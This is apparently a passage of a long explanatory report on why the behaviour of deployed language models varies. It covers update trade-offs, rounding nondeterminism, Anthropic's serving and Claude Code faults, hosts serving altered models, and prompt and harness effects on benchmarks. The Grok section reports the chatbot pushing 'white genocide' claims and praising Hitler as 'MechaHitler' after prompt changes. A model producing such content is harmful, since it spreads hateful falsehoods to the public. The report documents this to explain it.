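OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to Luna's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, for this update. Infobae reported the addendum's results. The new version made factual errors more often than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but still less often than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but gave exact figures for answer length and for its tests on health questions.

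| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12% shorter, and every health score fell. The largest drop was on HealthBench Hard, a set of harder questions, where the new version lost 4.4 points, about a sixth of its score. The main HealthBench score adjusts for length, so if the adjustment works as intended, that score didn't fall only because shorter answers included less information.

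The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench, which tests how a model handles mental-health situations, is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 0.97 points. If the old score is equally uncertain and the two are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

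None of this proves that the new style caused the errors, because the two finished versions of the model being compared may differ in other ways too. Even retraining with a new random seed can change what a model gets wrong. To isolate the effect of style, OpenAI would have to train several models from the same starting point, some with the style change and some without, and compare their errors. A simpler check would be to ask the old version for shorter answers in its system prompt. If its errors also rose, brevity would be a more likely cause.

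An earlier OpenAI update, in August 2026, also aimed for more direct answers to simple questions, but that time OpenAI reported fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on prompts about finance, medicine and law, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has independently verified those figures, as The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* points out. They also compare different models, so the benefits of a better model could have hidden any loss of accuracy from brevity. They do show that an update can aim for directness without the overall error rate going up.

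How brevity affects an error rate also depends on what the test counts. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is about 18%. Cutting the answer to 17 claims lowers that to about 16%, so the shorter answer should look slightly better. If the test instead counts the share of claims that are wrong, the error rate for an answer with one mistake in 20 claims is 5%. Removing three correct claims raises it to 5.9%, although the model has made no new mistake. When answers get shorter, a rise in the share of answers containing an error is therefore more worrying than a rise in the share of claims that are wrong.

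The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company has had to correct some of its published results before. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. Within hours, Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both later returned to their original values. On 22 September, OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had configured the test wrongly. But the Luna results are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, though an honest mistake in the test set-up is still possible.

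Luna's case differs from GPT-4o's in that OpenAI disclosed that the update made several scores worse. After the flattery episode, the company had promised to explain the known limitations of even minor updates. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compared the default model before and after an update to its handling of emotional distress. That update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The Luna addendum also compared results before and after the update.

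This requires dating each version, because one name can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that from 6 August ChatGPT used new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. Someone who complains about an error by "GPT-6 Luna" in October 2026 may likewise mean either of two versions with different error rates.

Users can find out that the Luna update increased factual errors, but not how much it reduced flattery in exchange. According to the technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how much each version flatters people.

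## Can behaviour change when only the serving hardware or software does?

A language model can give different answers even if nobody changes its weights, prompt or settings. Producing an answer takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and chips round the results. Most of the variation this rounding causes is harmless. Faults in serving software can also make answers worse for some users while others notice nothing, as happened at Anthropic in August and September 2025.

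### How rounding changes a word

Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the calculator adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order of the additions.

Chips have the same limitation in binary. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so 20.00 and 20.05 both round to 20.00. In 32-bit arithmetic (fp32), neighbouring numbers in that range are about 0.000002 apart, so the two values stay distinct.

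Small numerical differences can change which token a model produces. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Suppose "know" scores 20.05 and "have" scores 20.00. Both round to 20.00 in bf16, so the software picks whichever comes first in the model's vocabulary. If a different order of additions raises the score for "know" to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125, and the software picks "know" regardless of vocabulary order.

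Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a real case with these two words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". In the first run, the two words' scores differed by ln(49.75 ÷ 43.91), or 0.125, which is one bf16 step for scores between 16 and 32.

After one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so everything that follows may differ too. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in 1,000 tokens is

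1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

For an answer of 100 tokens it is about 10%, and for 10,000 tokens of reasoning a flip is almost certain.

The true rate can be higher than 0.1%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between the top two tokens in three small models. The gap was under 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and moving to another type of graphics chip (GPU) typically shifted it by about 0.06 in bf16. Roughly 0.6% of tokens were therefore close enough to flip, and half of the shifts go in the direction that causes a flip, so the flip rate is about 0.3% per token. In the paper's tests at temperature zero, 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text on at least two of three Nvidia chips.

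### Why other people's requests matter

The order of additions can also change on a single chip. A server handles many requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can do whole sums by itself. When it is too small to keep every core busy, the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The batch size depends on traffic, so other users' requests can change the wording of someone's answer, although no content passes between the requests.

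*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the variation users see in a model's answers to other people's use of the same server, which users can't control. It rejects a common explanation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order, for the computation that produces those answers. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers.

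The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company's engineers fixed the order of additions so that it no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The fix made the model slower to run. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

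Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test results. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Like bf16, fp16 has 16 bits, but it keeps more digits.

| Model | Accuracy, bf16 (points) | Accuracy, fp16 (points) | Accuracy, fp32 (points) | Answer length, bf16 (tokens) |
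|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, so an early flip can affect more text. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 set-ups means the best and worst must have differed by at least 17 points, or more than five of the 30 problems. The test's small size exaggerates the effect. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. None of the models had more than 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems.

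Running everything in fp32 nearly eliminates the variation but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full fp32. Cooper and colleagues found that extra precision alone does not eliminate the variation. Ten times the precision reduces flips to about a tenth, but some near-ties always remain. They instead used the same order of additions on every chip for most of the computation. The three chips then produced identical text in 11 of 12 tests, and the method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' compromise.

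They also found an apparent hardware effect that was caused by the date. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so a test that ran past midnight compared different prompts. This produced differences on up to 37.6% of problems between chips that otherwise agreed.

### When is the variation harmless?

Rounding differences of this kind are mostly harmless if they are as likely to improve an answer as to spoil it. Both birthplaces given for Feynman, for example, are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Averaging over more attempts also reduces the differences. When Yuan and colleagues let the first model in the table answer with some randomness, the standard deviation between bf16 set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem to 0.4 with 64, as one would expect from noise around a stable average.

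Someone who asks a medical question once gets a single answer, though, not the average. A bank that must reproduce a model's exact response for an auditor may be unable to do so.

Numerical noise can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights, and their arithmetic differs slightly. When Thinking Machines trained a model without correcting for this difference, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either applied a standard statistical correction or made both programs compute exactly the same numbers.

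When degradation is systematic, the errors mostly go in one direction, so repeating the question may not help, particularly if the same faulty server answers each time.

### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the company's serving infrastructure.

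The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

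Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a person whose first request went to the wrong type of server was likely to keep getting poor answers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted this way. On Google's cloud platform, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted.

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but a hypothetical example shows why the fault was easy to miss. Suppose the model completes 90% of tasks on the right server and 70% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, but for a user whose requests all go to the wrong server, it falls by 20.

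The second fault came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

The third fault, the clearest example of hidden coupling, started with an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, so they added a workaround.

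The cause was a mismatch in precision. The models calculated token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits. By default, the compiler may switch some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that had to agree on the best token could therefore run at different precisions. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest score as 20.05, and the next keeps only tokens that score at least 20.05. If the second step uses 20.00 as that token's score, it discards the best token.

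By August 2025 the engineers understood this and had rewritten the code that selects tokens. The rewrite fixed the mismatch, so they removed the workaround. The postmortem gives the release date as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

The code also used a fast, approximate operation to find the most probable tokens. Its mistakes were supposed to affect only improbable tokens, where they hardly matter. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. The workaround had also hidden this second bug for about eight months. Once the workaround was gone, the model could again lose its most probable token, this time because of the compiler bug.

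Removing a workaround after fixing the problem it was written for is normally good practice. But this one had acquired a second function, much like the supposedly obsolete product numbers in the Google example. Better documentation would not have helped, because nobody knew about that function.

The bug was also hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact operation, which now slowed processing much less than it once had. This fix slightly changed which tokens near the cut-off the model could choose, and Anthropic noted that a few users might want to readjust a sampling setting.

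Anthropic's usual benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, listed two faults. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. It published a full account of all three faults on 17 September.

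In that account, Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. In the status notice, it said only that it never *intentionally* does so. The qualification matters because the compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size depends on traffic. Demand may therefore have unintentionally affected who got bad answers.

### One model, several hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can serve it. Customers may assume they get the same model everywhere. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested this assumption for four of Meta's Llama models.

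Researchers sent each service 20 to 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. They generated reference answers in the same way from Meta's published weights, then compared the two groups character by character. If the service's answers differ more from the reference answers than answers within each group differ from one another, the service is probably running something else. The test accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic as legitimate, and checking a service on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

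In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services from nine companies failed tests of whether their output matched that of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of the two, Together AI, passed every test. Liang, who co-wrote the paper, is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

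These results are too old to guide a choice of provider today. Failing the test also doesn't mean that a service is worse, since the test detects any difference in the text. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy scores.

Serving software can greatly change a model's behaviour by formatting its input wrongly, as happened with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes a check of how well hosts handle tool calls, which are a model's requests for other software to do something, such as run a search. The check replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that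 the same model made 218 when an engineer ran it on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program.

The main cause was a security precaution in vLLM, which passed on only the settings that a template explicitly declared. Kimi's template needed a particular setting to add the marker for the start of the model's reply, but it accepted that setting without declaring it. Each program worked as designed, but vLLM silently dropped the setting, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering.

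Two smaller mismatches made things worse. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which Kimi's template then printed into the prompt as if it were text. vLLM also rejected tool calls whose labels did not have exactly the expected form, and the model sometimes copied such labels from earlier in a conversation. Moonshot's service avoided this by rewriting old labels before the model saw them.

After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. But the share of attempted calls that were valid fell from 88% (218 of 248) to 76% (1,007 of 1,325), so that percentage alone would have made the repair look harmful. Most of the remaining errors seem to have come from the model calling tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with extra software that vLLM lacked, so some of the reliability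 that customers credited to Kimi K2 came from that software rather than the published weights.

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that the model performs inconsistently across hosts. Moonshot's later announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, says that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users reported. It also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and others, but doesn't name the hosts or say how large the differences are. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so independent checks would be useful, though the vLLM case shows that the problem is real.

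### Compressed models

A host can save money by compressing a model, usually through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so many weights change noticeably. Unlike rounding that varies with the batch, this error is the same every time the model runs, so asking again and averaging the answers won't remove it.

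The average score may stay about the same even when compression changes many answers, if it corrects about as many as it spoils. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) makes this argument about diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The study varied the numerical precision, including an 8-bit format, and the type of GPU.

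Wrong answers can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues compared Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B with a 4-bit version of it. Both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code, while the 4-bit version produced nonsense such as a word followed by a row of exclamation marks. Moonshot says short tests can miss damage from compression, so its checks include a mathematics test with very long answers. Some compressed models don't work at all, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines ones that people had uploaded to public collections.

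An outsider can't always tell whether a host has compressed a model. Gao and colleagues' test was good at detecting 8-bit and 4-bit versions but poor at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, a difference few customers would object to. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of a model with 4 billion weights was detectable with every type of prompt tried, but that detection in smaller models depended on the prompt.

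Auditors also have to decide how much variation to allow. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats bf16 as honest service and an 8-bit format as an attack, which is too strict for a host that openly sells a compressed version at a lower price. Honest hosts do not all serve a model in the same way, so *API-TAIL* (2026) generates answers from the claimed model under many legitimate settings and flags a host only if more of its answers look unusual than those settings would explain. Allowing this variation makes cheating harder to detect. Other tests calibrated to accept the same settings could not detect a host that secretly used a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

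## How much depends on prompts, settings and the surrounding software?

In March and April 2026, about six months after Anthropic fixed the routing and arithmetic faults in its servers, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products. The servers were working properly, and developers who sent requests directly to the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

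### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code sends the model an effort setting, which controls how long it reasons before it answers. In February Anthropic set the default to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

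Anthropic made this change deliberately, trading quality for speed, and quality fell a little, as testing had led it to expect. But it misjudged how much users would mind, and they soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so it went back to a higher default on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the conversation and discard it after a period of inactivity. Someone who returned to a session after more than an hour therefore used up extra allowance, because the servers had to process the whole conversation again. Engineers decided to delete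 the old reasoning once, when the user returned, to shorten the conversation and reduce the allowance it used.

Their code instead deleted it on every later turn. If someone came back from lunch and exchanged ten more messages with Claude, the model should have had the reasoning from all ten turns, but it had only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning behind its current task. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because of the deletions, later requests also no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected, although the change was meant to save their allowance.

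The last change, the pair of length limits in the system prompt, arrived with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. That model tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It did not publish how many tasks the evaluation contained or how much the score normally varies between runs. The largest drop in a broad set of tests may partly be chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely. Withdrawing the limits on this evidence was sensible because they were easy to remove.

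### Why users saw one vague decline

| Change | In force | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for people who kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limits | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

One person might have noticed a decline in early March, and another only after long breaks in late March. None of the changes was in force between 11 and 15 April. Anyone who first tried Opus 4.7 on 16 April also got the length limits, and could not tell whether the model or the prompt was the problem. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

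Two unrelated experiments also kept Anthropic's engineers from reproducing the caching bug. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned how servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. A workaround had similarly hidden a compiler bug in Anthropic's servers until August 2025.

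The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. It depended on how Claude Code's context management, the programming interface and the model's reasoning worked together, so it was hard to spot by looking at only one part of the code. When Anthropic later tested its automated reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the other relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

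### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

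xAI's explanation was that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company claimed that this person had got round its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). It now promised extra checks and published Grok's system prompts.

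The answers fit this account, since an instruction placed before every question could well make the model bring up one topic even when asked about baseball. But outsiders could not inspect the altered prompt while it was in use, or the records of who had changed it, so they had to rely on xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised.

Because the prompts were public, outsiders could see part of the next incident. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*).

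xAI's own account, given on 12 July, blamed something else. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, engineers had updated code that runs upstream of the bot, and the update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones no longer intended for use. These altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, which puts its end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces.

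If that account is right, the problem was a hidden coupling much like the obsolete code at Knight Capital. Outsiders could not confirm it, because they could read the line added over the weekend but not the upstream code, and both changes were in place when the worst posts appeared. Only xAI could have run Grok with one change and not the other. The account also implies that the published prompt did not include everything the model received.

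Musk's remarks don fully match the official account. On 9 July he blamed Grok for being too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, according to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly pointed to the unfiltered online text from which such models first learn. These explanations are compatible if the old instructions brought out something the model had already learned. The incident would then be independent of the model only in the sense that nobody had changed the weights that night.

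The episode then affected a newer model through the web. Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched online and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI edited the prompt again to fix this.

### Does harmless rewording matter?

The Grok instructions asked for different behaviour, but researchers have also tested prompt changes that don't alter the meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the formatting, such as capital letters, spacing, and whether the answer options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B.

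These models are now old, and the gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number tried. For ten draws from a bell curve, the gap averages about three standard deviations, so the median gap corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. That is still enough to change a close comparison. When either the 13-billion-weight or the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points in one format, switching formats made the other model win by at least two points about 14% of the time.

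Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions in each of two prompt formats. In the first, it always replies with only a letter, such as "B". In the second, it writes a full sentence, such as "The answer is B", for 40 of its correct answers. A program that accepts only the letter would score the model at 90% in the first format and 50% in the second.

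Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models 12 differently worded prompt templates and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 with the model as judge. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

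The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The researchers also had people check the answers to 300 questions across six datasets. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong under the 12 templates. This supports the claim that average scores are fairly stable, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

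In that study, the conventional scoring of multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small open models on 52 tasks and found that accuracy varied less across formats with this method than with exact matching of written answers. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points across formats with exact matching, compared with 1.5 when the most probable option was taken as the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 5.5 and 3. Both studies therefore suggest that exact matching inflates sensitivity, but they disagree about scoring by probabilities. Sclar and colleagues had also mainly used probabilities, so exact matching can't explain most of their result.

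Calling the effect an artefact of scoring can also understate it. If a company's software accepts "B" but rejects "The answer is B", the product fails for the customer even when the model's answer is correct.

More recently, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) looked at individual questions instead of averages. In *The Wording Effect*, they had one language model reword each problem about 20 times on average, and another check that the correct answer stayed the same. Phi-4, a small open model, solved 93.4% of primary-school mathematics problems as originally worded, but 38.2% in every wording. Solving every wording is a severe test, because a model with a 95% chance of solving each of 20 rewordings, independently, would solve all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

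Nobody has compared that study's automatic checks with human judgement. In its main example, Phi-4 replied that a reworded problem about four books lacked enough information. Phi-4 may have been right, because the original problem states how much thinner the third book is than the second, while the rewording printed in the paper asks for that difference. The study also tested only open models with 7 to 34 billion weights.

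Larger models have similar weaknesses on some tasks. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles about which object is in front of which. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. Adding irrelevant statements changed whether GPT-5-mini was right on 29.4% of puzzles. Its average accuracy barely moved because 14.8% went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right.

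It is hard to predict which wording will matter. In *MemToC* (2026), removing one sentence that told Llama-3.1-8B it could not call a tool again made the model follow correct tool results 9.3 points less often. The sentence contained no information about the tool's reliability. But in *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording the rules for using tools in a forecasting system changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points.

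### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference came from the harness, which is the software surrounding the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

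The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. Comparing them at equal effort changes the size of the gap but not the conclusion.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
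| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort setting moved Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 points with the Provider Adapter, so the effect of effort depends on the harness. The Provider Adapter also produced higher scores for less money. At maximum effort, the test cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had looked into the problem in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each time, much as the caching bug had forced Claude to do in Claude Code. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping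 the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra show the same pattern.

### How typical is such a large gap?

Harnesses also affect scores in programming, where an agent has to find files, run code and recover from errors over many steps. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other when they shared a harness, but moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to the Claude Code harness raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. The researchers argue from such cases that, on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable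 models.

That claim is plausible, but the paper supports it with selected, striking examples, and six models chosen because they lead the rankings are bound to have similar scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved the same model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so a new harness can greatly increase the cost even when the score barely changes. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, also found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

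Small tests can exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness shifted GPT-4o's result by up to four tasks out of 15, or 26.7 percentage points, but rerunning Claude Sonnet with nothing changed also shifted its result by two tasks.

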